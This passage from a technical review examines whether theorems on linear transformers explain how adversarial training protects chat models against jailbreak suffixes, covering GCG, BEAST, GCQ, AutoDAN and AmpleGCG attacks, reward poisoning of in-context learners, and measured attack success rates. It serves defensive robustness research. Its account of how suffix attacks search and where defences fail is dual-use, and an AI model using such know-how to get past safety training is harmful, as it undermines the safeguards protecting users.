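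Kumano and colleagues proved a similar trade-off for their transformers. With one strong feature of size 1 that is right 95% of the time and 99 weak features of size 0.05 that are always right, the standard model classifies every clean query correctly. The adversarially pretrained model misclassifies the 5% of queries on which the strong feature is wrong. In Kumano's Gaussian tasks, the loss of clean accuracy persists even with unlimited data if $r$ is at least 2, whatever the size of the attack. The gain in robustness occurs under the same conditions.

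All these proofs depend on the data. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, because images from different classes in the test sets were far enough apart for a single classifier to be both accurate and robust. If so, the accuracy that image models lose in practice would come from how researchers train them.

### The cost in examples

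Robust prediction can also need more data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. It classified its training images correctly even under attack, but its accuracy on new images was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% without one. They then proved that for two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions, a single example can be enough for 99% clean accuracy, but any learning algorithm needs on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to be robust to a fixed shift in every feature.

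Kumano proved the corresponding result for examples in a prompt. One example is enough for clean prediction, but robust prediction needs on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples. To see why, suppose there are 10,000 features, each with variance one, the mean $\mu$ has length 100, and the attacker can move the query by 99. A model that knew $\mu$ exactly would still have a signal of 1 after the attack and be wrong on 16% of queries.

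The model has to estimate the direction of $\mu$ by averaging examples, and any error in the estimate reduces the signal. With one example, the noise in the estimate is about as long as $\mu$, and the signal along the estimated direction is about 71. This is more than enough for clean queries, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but the attack removes 99 and reverses nearly every answer. With 100 examples, the signal is about 99.5, which leaves 0.5 after the attack and gives an error rate of about 31%. With 1,000 examples, the error rate is about 17%.

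The model needs the extra examples because the attack is nearly as large as the signal, not because the training is adversarial. The variances here are equal, so standard and adversarial training aim for the same rule. Against an attack of 50 instead of 99, a single example would leave a signal of about 21, and the model would make almost no errors.

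## What must hold for results on linear transformers to apply to language models

The theorems on short suffixes and perturbed embeddings describe a one-layer model that learns linear rules from numbers. Fu and colleagues and Fu and Wang use them to explain why chat models resist jailbreaks. That step relies on five premises:

1. The tokens of a chat prompt act like the labelled examples of a regression prompt.
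2. Changing a token is like moving an example's input by a bounded distance.
3. A large error on the query corresponds to harmful compliance.
4. Linear attention responds to attacks and to training much as softmax attention does.
5. Training the linear model from its special starting weights has the same effect as fine-tuning a pretrained chat model.

If all five conditions held, the formulas would describe how a chat model's robustness depends on the length of its training suffixes. If some fail, the theorems can still suggest a mechanism, such as giving less weight to every part of the prompt, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

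### Premise 1: tokens act like examples

Fu and colleagues replace each token with its one-hot code, a vector with one entry per vocabulary token, all zero except for a single 1. They treat these codes as feature vectors, like the inputs $x_i$, and the next token as the label $y_i$. They acknowledge that in text each token is both an input and the label of the token before it, whereas the regression prompt keeps inputs and labels separate.

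A real attacker has more power than the one in the theorem, who changes the inputs in the suffix but leaves their labels correct. Swapping a token in a jailbreak suffix changes both an input and the previous token's label.

It is harder to say what corresponds to the hidden vector $w$ in a language model. In the regression task, the model must infer $w$ from the examples in the prompt. When a user asks how to build a bomb and adds twenty meaningless tokens, no rule specific to that prompt links each token to the next. During training, the model learned the rules of English and the policy of refusing such requests, which are the same in every prompt.

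The analogy works better for attacks that fill the prompt with demonstrations of harmful behaviour. The hidden rule could be "comply with whatever the user asks", and the demonstrations are examples of it. Fu and colleagues cite such attacks as one reason to study long prompts, but the attack they use in training is GCG, whose suffixes have no obvious counterpart to $w$.

The theorems also assume that $w$ averages zero over all tasks, so a model has no prior knowledge to use and can do no better than answer zero if it ignores its examples. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024) gives $w$ a non-zero average, to represent tasks that have something in common. Linear attention alone then makes an error that it cannot remove, but adding a linear version of the feedforward layer, the other main component of a transformer, reduces that error. In a chat model, the common part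 would include the tendency to refuse harmful requests. A chat model that gave its prompt less weight might therefore fall back on refusal rather than zero. That would be better for the defender, but the theorems do not cover this case.

One-hot codes also have far too many entries for the theory's model to learn from. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, $d$ is 32,000, and a prompt of 100 tokens supplies only 100 examples. If all tokens are equally common, ordinary training gives a multiplier of roughly

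$$\frac{1}{1 + (d+1)/N} \approx 0.003,$$

and the error on clean prompts is 99.7% of the zero predictor's. Such a model ignores its prompt before any adversarial training, which leaves almost nothing to shrink. Chat models avoid this by using embeddings with far fewer entries and by relying on what they learned in training. Fu and Wang add an embedding layer to the theory, but their model still has to infer a new $w$ from every prompt.

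The linear model's prediction is a sum over the examples, so their order makes no difference, and an adversarial "suffix" would have the same effect at the start of the prompt. In text, the order of tokens matters. In He and Xing's softmax model, a learned encoding of position adds a term to their bound that does not shrink as prompts get longer. In their simulations, models with the encoding were also more sensitive to altered examples. The linear theory may therefore leave out a source of vulnerability, although a chat model could also use position to recognise a suspicious suffix.

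### Premise 2: changing a token is like a bounded perturbation

Swapping one token for another changes one entry of the one-hot code from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which moves the code a distance of $\sqrt 2$. Fu and colleagues treat each adversarial token as a replacement for a blank padding token, so the search for a suffix becomes a search within radius $\sqrt 2$. But their theorem on suffix length assumes that the radius $\varepsilon$ grows like $\sqrt d$. For a vocabulary of 32,000, $\sqrt d$ is about 179, more than a hundred times $\sqrt 2$.

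The two figures agree when each is divided by the length of the data vectors. A one-hot code has length 1, so a swap moves it by 1.41 times its length. A Gaussian input whose entries have variance one has length about $\sqrt d$, so a radius of $\sqrt{2d}$ also lets an attack move it by 1.41 times its length. Only this ratio matters in the theory. If every input and the radius shrink by a factor of ten, both $\Gamma\Lambda$ and $\varepsilon^2\psi$ in the formula for the trained weights shrink by a factor of 10,000, so the model keeps the same share of its ordinary weight.

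Real tokens form a discrete set, and any two different tokens are exactly $\sqrt 2$ apart, so "bombs" is no closer to "bomb" than "Tuesday" is. The theorem's attacker can also choose any point between tokens, including a blend of thousands of tokens that nobody could type.

For a guarantee, this errs on the safe side, since a model that withstands every point within the radius also withstands every token. However, it can greatly exaggerate the attack. Suppose the attacker wants to push the input along some direction $v$, which gives each token a score. If the scores look like random numbers, the best of 32,000 tokens pushes the input only about a sixtieth as far along $v$ as the best point within the radius. If one token has nearly all the score, it pushes the input about 70% as far. Training against every point within the radius could therefore shrink the weights much more than a defence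 against tokens requires, and reduce accuracy on clean prompts more.

Fu and Wang model attacks on embeddings during training and attacks on inputs during testing, which is closer to practice than treating the two as the same. But their test attacker still changes each input continuously, so the objection also applies to their theorem.

### Premise 3: regression error stands for harmful compliance

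In both settings, an attacker manipulates the end of a prompt to make the model behave wrongly, and training teaches the model to behave correctly anyway. Fu and colleagues base their analogy on this similarity, but they note that a suffix jailbreak is a targeted attack, meant to produce a specified harmful answer, while their own attack is untargeted and meant to cause any large error.

Anwar and colleagues instead compare jailbreaks to untargeted attacks. The disagreement arises because GCG optimises a suffix to make the reply start with one chosen opening, while the judge accepts any reply that shows the harmful behaviour. Neither test counts every error as a success. For example, a suffix that turns the reply into gibberish causes a large error but no jailbreak.

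This would not matter if the robust risk were close to zero, because an attacker who can't move the prediction far from the truth can't force a particular wrong answer. But the bounds are too loose to show that the risk is this low, and the average squared error can fall a lot while attacks still succeed. In the earlier worked case, training on 10 altered examples cut the robust risk from about 470 to 60. Suppose an attack succeeds when the prediction misses by more than 5, slightly more than the size of a typical label. The typical miss falls from about 31 to 11, so nearly every attack succeeds both before and after training.

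The regression model also has no way to refuse. A chat model can give a safe reply to any harmful request, and adversarial training rewards it for doing so. The closest thing to refusing in regression is always predicting zero, which defeats the attacker but is wrong on nearly every prompt. The theory therefore penalises the equivalent of refusing, although a chat model should refuse harmful requests. The theory also has no counterpart to harmless requests, which a chat model must learn to tell apart from harmful ones.

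Kumano partly relaxes this premise by replacing regression error with the error rate on a two-class task, where targeted and untargeted attacks are the same because there is only one wrong answer. Even if the two classes are read as "comply" and "refuse", the attack in Kumano's theorem differs from a jailbreak because it pushes queries of both classes towards the wrong answer, while a jailbreak only pushes towards compliance. The theorem also leaves the examples clean, so it does not model an adversarial suffix.

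### Premise 4: linear attention behaves like softmax attention

Fu and colleagues justify the linear model by citing *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023), in which Ahn, Yun and colleagues trained small linear transformers on regression prompts and compared the training with published results on full transformers. The linear models reproduced several peculiarities of training full transformers. For example, Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight, did much better than plain stochastic gradient descent, and the gradient noise included unusually many extreme values.

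This is evidence about how easily the models train. Ahn and colleagues did not test whether linear and softmax models learn the same procedure or fail under the same attacks. They noted that removing the softmax may change which tokens the model attends to, and that regression may not capture the features of language data. The smallest model in which they found all the peculiarities had three layers, while the theorems of Fu and colleagues and of Fu and Wang cover only one-layer models.

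Anwar and colleagues tested the premise more directly. They trained GPT-2-style models of several depths on the same regression task as the linear transformers, then used their formula for hijacking a linear transformer to alter examples in the prompts. One-layer linear transformers gave almost exactly the attacker's target answer. GPT-2-style models of every depth tested made large errors but did not give that answer.

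The result rules out the simplest version of the premise, since a model that computed the linear formula on these prompts would have output the target value. It is less damaging to the suffix theory, which concerns the size of the error, because the errors did carry over. But this supports the theory only weakly, because with 40 examples of 20 entries each, the false label given by the formula is typically more than ten times the size of an ordinary one, and a value that far outside the training data could disrupt almost any model's predictions.

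*Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* also uses tests outside the training distribution to challenge the idea that transformers run a standard regression algorithm. Two procedures can give the same predictions on ordinary prompts but different predictions on unusual ones, such as adversarial prompts.

#### What the softmax changes

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, worked out what one softmax layer can do on a classification task whose inputs all have length one. Before a final conversion to probabilities, its prediction can take the form

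$$c \sum_{i=1}^N y_i\, \frac{e^{\kappa\, x_i \cdot x_q}}{\sum_{j=1}^N e^{\kappa\, x_j \cdot x_q}},$$

where $y_i$ is the one-hot code of example $i$'s class, and $c$ and $\kappa$ are constants that the model learns. This is still a gradient step, but in a space where similarity falls off exponentially with squared distance, and with a step size that depends on the prompt. The layers they trained behaved much like this formula, and softmax attention outperformed linear attention on harder versions of the task.

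Dragutinović and colleagues did not study attacks, but their formula shows how vulnerability could change. The weights on the examples are positive and add up to one, which limits the influence an attacker can give one example, though it can still take a large share. Suppose 99 examples are at right angles to the query, the attacker makes a 100th identical to it, and $\kappa$ is 4. The 100th example then gets $e^4/(e^4+99)$, or about 36%, of the total weight. Plain linear attention, which multiplies each label by its example's similarity to the query and divides by $N$, would multiply that example's label by only 1/100.

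Softmax also changes the effect of shrinking the key-query matrix. In the linear model, dividing this matrix by ten divides every example's contribution by ten, and the protection in the suffix theorem comes from this reduction. In a softmax layer, the same change makes the attention weights more equal, but they still add up to one. If the matrix shrinks to zero, every token gets the same weight, so a suffix of 120 tokens after a request of 80 receives 60% of the attention.

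Fu and colleagues adjusted only the query and key matrices when they trained chat models, and those matrices cannot reduce the total attention in a softmax layer. They can direct attention away from the suffix, which would be a more selective defence than the one in the theorem. The chat models may still have become less sensitive to the whole prompt, because later layers could also respond differently to what the attention passes on, but the theorem does not show how.

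There is some evidence that adversarial training across tasks also helps softmax models. Kumano trained six-layer softmax transformers to classify images from a few labelled examples and tested them on classes absent from training. On the Caltech-256 image set, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%. Here too, the attacker altered only the query.

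### Premise 5: the training is comparable

In the suffix theorem, training starts from very small weights, with several blocks set to zero, and continues indefinitely. In the worked case with 10 altered examples, the theorem's condition on the starting weights keeps the initial multiplier below 0.005 if all directions start alike. Adversarial training then raises it to 0.22, while ordinary training from a similar start would raise it to 0.83. Adversarial training in the theorem therefore limits how much the model's use of its examples grows, but never reduces that use.

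A chat model has already learned to use its prompt before adversarial training begins, which corresponds to starting the linear model's multiplier above its final value. This starting point doesn't change the final result in the linear model. When $\Lambda = I$, the surrogate loss is a quadratic function of the multiplier with a single minimum, so training that starts from the ordinary model at 0.83 also ends at 0.22. A short run would stop between these values and give less protection than the formula implies.

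Experiments beyond the linear model also support this premise. Anwar and colleagues trained some eight-layer GPT-2-style models on adversarial prompts for 500,000 steps, and others on ordinary prompts for 500,000 steps and then on adversarial prompts for 100,000. The two methods gave similar robustness. Kumano's main theorem does not depend on the starting weights, because it assumes only that training reaches the lowest loss.

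Chat models are also trained in ways that these results do not address. Fu and colleagues kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only small added matrices, a method called LoRA. Their loss included a utility term, while the theorem's objective includes only the loss under attack. Adding clean prompts to the regression objective would raise the multiplier towards its ordinary value.

The chat models could already refuse harmful requests before adversarial training. The training may have made them more robust by teaching them to refuse in more situations, rather than by changing how they learn from their prompts. The linear model starts with no such behaviour, so the theory cannot be used to determine which explanation is correct.

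### Where the argument is weakest

The premises about bounded perturbations and training are the easiest to defend, because the continuous attack includes every token swap and different starting points can lead to similar robustness. Further theory could address the premise about softmax attention. Zhang and colleagues' robustness bound assumes linear attention, and they say the main obstacle to extending it is that their result on ridge regression has no softmax version. The premises about tokens and harmful compliance are harder to defend, because a more realistic architecture would not by itself provide a hidden task or a way to refuse.

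The newer theories each relax only part of the argument, and none of them combines softmax attention, an adversarial suffix and adversarial training.

| Premise | Support | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tokens act like examples | One-hot codes resemble feature vectors, and next tokens resemble labels | A harmful request with a GCG suffix has no clear hidden task $w$ |
| 2. Changing a token is like a bounded perturbation | Relative to the length of the data, $\sqrt 2$ and a radius of order $\sqrt d$ agree | Tokens are discrete, so the continuous attack can be far too strong |
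| 3. Regression error stands for harmful compliance | Both attacks manipulate the end of a prompt to cause wrong behaviour | A jailbreak needs a particular kind of answer, and regression has no refusal |
| 4. Linear attention behaves like softmax attention | Ahn and colleagues found similar training behaviour | Anwar and colleagues found that attacks built for linear models do not force their target in GPT-2-style models |
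| 5. The training is comparable | Adversarial fine-tuning worked about as well as adversarial pretraining in GPT-2-style models | Chat models can already refuse, and their training also rewards ordinary helpfulness |

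## Experiments on small transformers trained from scratch

The theorems do not establish whether a transformer with softmax attention responds to adversarial training as linear transformers do. This is hard to test on chat models, because a chat prompt rarely has a single correct answer and nobody knows exactly which procedure the model applies to it. Researchers can instead train small transformers from scratch on regression or classification prompts, where they choose the task, control the attack and can calculate the correct answer to every prompt. These small models can also use softmax attention.

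### Altered examples in regression prompts

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed experiments of this kind. Their paper, *Adversarial Robustness of In-Context Learning in Transformers for Linear Regression*, is an earlier version of the one with the hijacking theorem. They trained GPT-2-style models with eight layers and 6.4 million parameters for 500,000 steps. Each prompt contained 40 examples with 20-dimensional inputs.

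Their attack picks a few examples at random and takes 100 gradient steps to bring the prediction close to a chosen wrong answer. A feature attack changes the inputs of those examples, a label attack changes their labels, and a joint attack changes both. Only the number of steps limits the size of a change.

Before adversarial training, a feature attack on one example brought the prediction very close to the target, while label attacks generally had to alter several examples. The label attacks may have stopped too early, in which case this difference isn't evidence of partial robustness to false labels. Anwar and colleagues saw the same pattern when they attacked ordinary least squares, even though changing one label by enough can move that method's prediction to any value. Their attacks used 1,000 steps of size 0.01. With those settings, changing one typical label moves the least-squares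 prediction only about 40% of the way to the target, while changing seven moves it about 97%. The robustness results below come from 100-step attacks, so they may also overstate how well the models would withstand a longer attack.

For adversarial training, Anwar and colleagues cut the attack to five gradient steps and altered either one or three examples in every prompt. Adversarial fine-tuning worked about as well as adversarial training from the start, but took about 1.1 million gradient computations, including the ordinary training before it, instead of 3 million. These totals count each attack step and each weight update as one computation.

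How far the protection carried over depended on the type of attack.

| Attack in training | Protection against label attacks | Protection against feature attacks | Protection against joint attacks | Loss of accuracy on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Large | Modest | Modest | Moderate |
| Features | Modest | Large | Large | Very small |

Feature training works well against joint attacks because 20 of the 21 numbers that a joint attack changes in each example belong to the input. Models trained on three altered examples were also much harder to hijack by altering seven, especially if the training attacks changed features. With feature attacks, training on even a single altered example helped against attacks on seven or more.

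Anwar and colleagues found that, in models without adversarial training, longer prompts improved robustness when the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but made almost no difference when the attacker could alter a fixed proportion. Extra layers did not improve robustness. The results for longer prompts agree with the theory of short suffixes, in which the damage depends on the attacker's share of the prompt. However, most methods that detect outliers also fail once the proportion of bad data is high enough, so these results do not favour either explanation.

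### Shrinkage or a way to discount outliers?

Feature training made the GPT-2-style models much more robust to feature attacks with almost no loss of clean accuracy, which is hard to explain by shrinkage alone. In the one-layer linear model, any given reduction in the attacker's influence raises the error on clean prompts by a fixed amount. With 40 examples and 20-dimensional inputs, halving the influence of every example raises the clean error from 34% to 51% of the zero predictor's, whatever the attack radius. If three of the 40 training examples are altered and the radius is $\sqrt{20}$, the suffix formula predicts a clean error of 58%.

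The models resisted the kind of change they had trained on, whether false labels or altered inputs, much better than the other kind. This supports the same conclusion, because a model that gave every example less weight would reduce the effect of both kinds by the same factor.

A model that identified altered examples and gave them less weight could be robust without losing clean accuracy. The prompts contain enough information for this. If the attacker alters $k$ of the 40 examples, the true vector $w$ still fits the other $40-k$ exactly. Any other vector can agree with $w$ on at most 19 of the clean examples, so it fits at most $k+19$ in total, counting the altered ones. The true vector therefore fits the most examples as long as $k$ is at most ten. Choosing the vector that fits the most examples would work against both three and seven altered examples, which would explain why training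 on three helps against seven. A model would need some shortcut to find this vector, because there are about 140 billion ways to choose 20 examples from 40, too many to try by brute force.

A model could use input length as a shortcut for detecting feature attacks. Nearly all clean inputs in this task have a length between 3 and 6, so an altered input of length 15 stands out on its own. False labels are harder to detect because true labels vary widely, so the model has to compare each one with the rest of the prompt. A model that gave less weight to large labels would sometimes discount correct ones. This might explain why training on label attacks reduced clean accuracy more than training on feature attacks did, but no one has tested it.

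The training procedure may explain part of the result. These models predict a label after each example in the prompt, and the loss averages all the predictions. Predictions made before the first altered example use only clean data. These make up about half of all predictions when one example at a random position is altered, and about a quarter when three are. The training therefore rewarded clean accuracy directly, which the objective in the suffix theorem does not. A model that applied one fixed multiplier to every prompt would still have to compromise between clean and attacked predictions, so this does not make pure shrinkage an adequate explanation.

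No one has identified the procedure that the adversarially trained models use. One could look for it by changing a clean example slightly and measuring how far the prediction moves. Shrinkage implies a weak response in every prompt, while a model that discounts outliers should respond normally to clean examples and weakly only to suspicious ones.

Anwar and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, attacks built for one small model usually worked on another that differed only in its random starting weights. Attacks transferred poorly between larger models, which suggests that models with the same architecture and training data can learn different procedures for the same task.

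The closest thing to an identified mechanism is Mamba's gate, which suppresses outliers. Li and colleagues trained Mamba on prompts containing outliers, and their result covers test outliers that differ from those in training in direction, size and frequency. But these outliers are fixed patterns added to the inputs, and no attacker adjusts them to get past the gate.

### Attacks on the query

The learned procedure is easier to interpret when the attacker shifts only the query. The linear transformer's output is then a weighted sum of the query's entries, so Kumano could compare the weights in that sum directly with those of the best possible classifier.

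Ten of the 100 features in the synthetic tasks carry signal, each with a different noise level ($r = 10$). The means of these ten rise from 0.1 to 1, but their variances rise faster, from 0.01 to 10. The best rule for clean data gives the weakest feature 100 times as much weight as the strongest because the weakest is so much less noisy. But an attacker can easily reverse the weakest feature. Against the shifts of length 0.8 used in this experiment, the best rule gives the weakest and strongest features about equal weight and relies most on the features in between.

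The table shows the accuracy of ten-layer linear transformers trained on 1,000 tasks. The last row gives the accuracy of the two ideal rules, calculated from the means and variances.

| Examples per prompt | Ordinary training, clean | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
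| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |
| Ideal rule | 99.3% | 5.4% | 94.3% | 77.8% |

With 1,000 examples, the adversarially trained models come within 0.2 percentage points of the highest accuracy any classifier could reach under attack. The ordinary models get 45% under attack, compared with 5% for the ideal clean rule, so they have evidently not reached that rule. Their robustness also varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Ordinary training on longer prompts generally made the models more accurate on clean queries and less accurate on attacked ones.

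In a larger run with 40,000 tasks and 100,000 examples per prompt, robust error fell as Kumano added layers, and the weights of the ten-layer model pointed almost exactly in the ideal direction. Depth helps here because extra layers let the model adjust for more noise levels. It does not bring this benefit in the regression task of Anwar and colleagues, where all directions are equally noisy.

This strongly supports Kumano's theorems about what adversarial training produces, but under favourable conditions. Each layer had only four trainable numbers, which Kumano chose to match the symmetry of the tasks, so the ten-layer model had 40 in all. The experiment does not show that a linear transformer with all its weights trainable would learn the same solution.

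The six-layer softmax models that Kumano trained on images had to tell apart two new classes using 50 examples of each. They received each image as a list of 256 or 512 numbers summarising it, and the attacker could change the numbers for the query image. On the two larger image sets, the largest allowed change corresponds to an average shift of about 2% of the brightness range in each pixel value.

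| Image set | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | Ordinary | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |

A model that gave the same answer to every query would score 50% in both columns, since the two classes are equally common. On Tiny ImageNet, the adversarially trained model scores less than three points above that under attack, and it lost ten points on clean images. Most of its apparent gain under attack is the rise from below 50% to 50%. The Caltech-256 result is more convincing, because the model scores 12 points above 50% under attack and keeps nearly all its clean accuracy. Kumano evaluated the models with two kinds of 100-step attack, both stronger than the ten-step attack used in training, so the gain is unlikely to come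 from a weak test.

### Learning from poisoned rewards

In regression and image prompts, the examples are fixed before the model answers. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) studied a transformer that gathers its own examples by acting. Its prompt records past actions and the rewards they brought, and it learns which action is best from this record, without changing its weights. This kind of model is called a decision-pretrained transformer because it first trains on many tasks to predict the best action from such a record.

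The main task is a five-armed bandit, a choice among five slot machines with unknown average payouts between 0 and 1. The model, a four-layer GPT-2-style transformer, plays 500 rounds. In 40% of them, an attacker changes the reward the model sees by an amount that depends on the machine. During adversarial training, each of 200 tasks has its own attacker, which learns to reduce the model's true winnings, while the model learns to predict the best machine from the poisoned record.

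The table shows the regret, which is the total payout lost by not always choosing the best machine. The learned attack in each row comes from attackers trained against that row's method, and the random attack shifts the rewards by arbitrary amounts.

| Method | No attack | Random attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained transformer | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Ordinary transformer | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
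| Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| A bandit algorithm designed for corrupted rewards | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

Choosing machines at random would give a regret of about 167, so the adversarially trained model's robustness clearly doesn't come from ignoring its prompt. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to account for the attacker when estimating payouts. Suppose the attacker adds 2 to a machine's reward in 40% of rounds, and ordinary rewards vary by about 0.3. The recorded rewards then fall into two separate groups, and the group with more rounds shows the true payout. A model trained on many such records could learn to estimate the payout from that group, whereas a simple average would be 0.8 too high.

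Under the random attack, the adversarially trained model does no better than the ordinary one, and worse than it does under an attack designed to hurt it. This suggests that the correction is partly specific to the attackers in training. In a related task with ten actions whose rewards depend on shared features, the adversarially trained model's regret was 3.9 without an attack but only 1.8 under attackers trained against another algorithm. A trained attacker tends to manipulate rewards in predictable ways, and the model may be using that pattern to help identify the best action.

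Sasnauskas and colleagues also tried adaptive attackers, which choose each change based on the model's earlier actions. A model trained against non-adaptive attackers had a regret of 22.8 against non-adaptive attackers and 88.1 against adaptive ones, close to the ordinary transformer's 97.9. Training against adaptive attackers gave broader protection, with a regret of 37.1 against adaptive attackers and 38.0 against non-adaptive ones, but it raised the model's regret without any attack from 13.8 to 21.3.

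## Tests of the theory's predictions on chat models

The theories of in-context learning make two predictions that researchers can test on chat models. The first is that suffix attacks succeed more often as $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ rises, where $M_{\text{test}}$ is the length of the attack and $M_{\text{train}}$ is the length of the training suffixes. The second is that a model combines robustness and usefulness better if the singular values of its embedding matrix are closer together. Fu and colleagues tested the first prediction, and Fu and Wang tested the second. Both studies found some of the predicted effects, but other explanations predict much the same results.

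### The suffix-length experiment

Fu and colleagues used five chat models: Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained six copies of each, each with a different GCG suffix length (5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens). Each of the 125 training steps used 56 ordinary instructions and 8 harmful requests with GCG suffixes attached. The model learned to answer the harmful requests with one of four stock refusals.

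They then attacked each copy with suffixes of eight lengths between 5 and 120 tokens, using 100 harmful requests. The copy gave ten replies to each attack prompt, and the attack counted as a success if a judge model found any of them harmful. GCG ran for 500 steps in these tests, compared with 150 in training, so it searched more thoroughly. The tests also included longer suffixes than the copies had trained on.

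The tests also included four suffix attacks that were not used to train the copies. BEAST extends a suffix token by token and keeps the most promising versions. GCQ does much of its search on a substitute model and queries the target to check the results. AutoDAN produces a readable suffix, and AmpleGCG is a language model that other researchers had already trained to generate suffixes.

Six training lengths and eight test lengths give 48 success rates for each model and attack. Fu and colleagues calculated the correlation between these rates and $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. For GCG, the attack used in training, the correlation was 0.93 on Vicuna and 0.86 on Mistral. For BEAST, it was 0.63 on Vicuna and 0.29 on Mistral. The table shows the other three models.

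| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| BEAST | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| GCQ | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| AmpleGCG | 0.37 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| AutoDAN | 0.13 | −0.12 | 0.16 |

On Llama-3-8B, the ratio predicts the success of GCG and of no other attack. Fu and colleagues attribute the low correlations for AmpleGCG and AutoDAN to the strength of the defence. Training reduced the success of both attacks to nearly zero in most cases, which leaves almost no variation for the ratio to predict. This explanation is reasonable, but it means these results do not test the theory. AmpleGCG is also easy to resist here because its suffixes come from a ready-made generator that does not adapt to the defended model.

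For BEAST and GCQ, the paper suggests instead that training on a single attack may not generalise well to others. The theory does not explain this difference, because it defines an attacker only by how many examples it can alter and how far it can move them. It has no way to represent the difference between two search methods that produce different suffixes of the same length.

The result was more regular when Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with BEAST as the training attack. The correlation for GCG was 0.91 on Vicuna and 0.88 on Qwen. Training on 30-token BEAST suffixes cut the success rate of both attacks from nearly 100% to around 20%. The relationship with length therefore does not depend on training with GCG, at least on these two models.

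#### How large is a reduction of "at least 30%"?

Fu and colleagues report that training on 20-token suffixes reduces attack success by at least 30%, but they do not specify whether they mean percentage points. On vulnerable models the drop is much larger than 30 points. On Vicuna-13B, a bigger model they tested separately, GCG's success rate fell by 80 to 92 points, depending on the length of the attack.

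A 30-point drop is hardly possible in some of the other settings. Fu and Wang later attacked the unmodified Llama-2-7B with the same 100 requests and attack settings, using 20-token suffixes and five replies per prompt. GCQ succeeded on 9% of requests and AutoDAN on 11%. Apart from sampling error, using ten replies instead of five could at most double these rates, to 18% and 22%, so neither could fall by 30 points. If the claim covers every model and attack, it must refer to a relative reduction, such as a fall from 10% to 7%.

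### What the correlation tests

Fu and colleagues report correlations only for $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. But if attacks succeed more often when they are longer, and less often after training on longer suffixes, their success will correlate with almost any formula that has $M_{\text{test}}$ in the numerator and $M_{\text{train}}$ in the denominator. To support the square root in particular, it would have to fit the data better than other exponents do.

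The design of the experiment makes the alternatives hard to tell apart. Across the 48 combinations of lengths, $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ has a correlation of 0.96 with the plain ratio $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$ and 0.83 with $1/M_{\text{train}}$. If attack success were inversely proportional to the length of the training suffix and did not depend on the length of the attack, its correlation with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ would still be 0.83, which is higher than the 0.76 for GCG on Llama-3-8B and not far below the figures for Mistral, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5.

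The p-values, which are as small as $10^{-21}$, do not help with this problem. They are calculated as if the 48 rates were independent, but the rates come from only six trained copies of each model and the same 100 requests. They are also evidence only that there is some linear relationship, not that this ratio describes it best.

The theorem also does not imply a linear relationship. The last term of its bound is the fourth power of the ratio, and the bound applies to a squared error, which can grow indefinitely, whereas a success rate cannot exceed 100%. The theory implies only that two combinations of lengths with the same ratio should have a similar last term in the bound, if the prompts are otherwise alike.

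#### A comparison on Vicuna-13B

The results for Vicuna-13B allow a rough check of this implication. The table gives the percentage of requests on which GCG succeeded.

| Training suffix | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 94 | 99 | 96 | 98 | 96 | 99 | 98 |
| 5 tokens | 11 | 19 | 30 | 53 | 55 | 67 | 70 | 68 |
| 20 tokens | 12 | 9 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

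*Columns show the length of the attack suffix in tokens.*

These figures are evidence that an attack's success rate does not depend on the ratio $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$ alone. An attack four times as long as the training suffix succeeded on 30% of requests after training at length 5 (a 20-token attack), but on only 6% after training at length 20 (an 80-token attack). With 100 requests, a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Training suffixes therefore did not have to grow in proportion to the attack, which is the practical part of Fu and colleagues' claim.

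The square-root ratio passes the same check. It equals 0.447 both for a 5-token attack after training at length 5 and for an 80-token attack after training at length 20. The success rates are 11% and 6%, a difference that could be chance. But this is the only pair in the table with exactly equal ratios, and other formulas fit the 16 rates for the trained models about as well.

| Formula | Correlation with GCG's success on the trained Vicuna-13B |
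|---|---|
| $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ | 0.97 |
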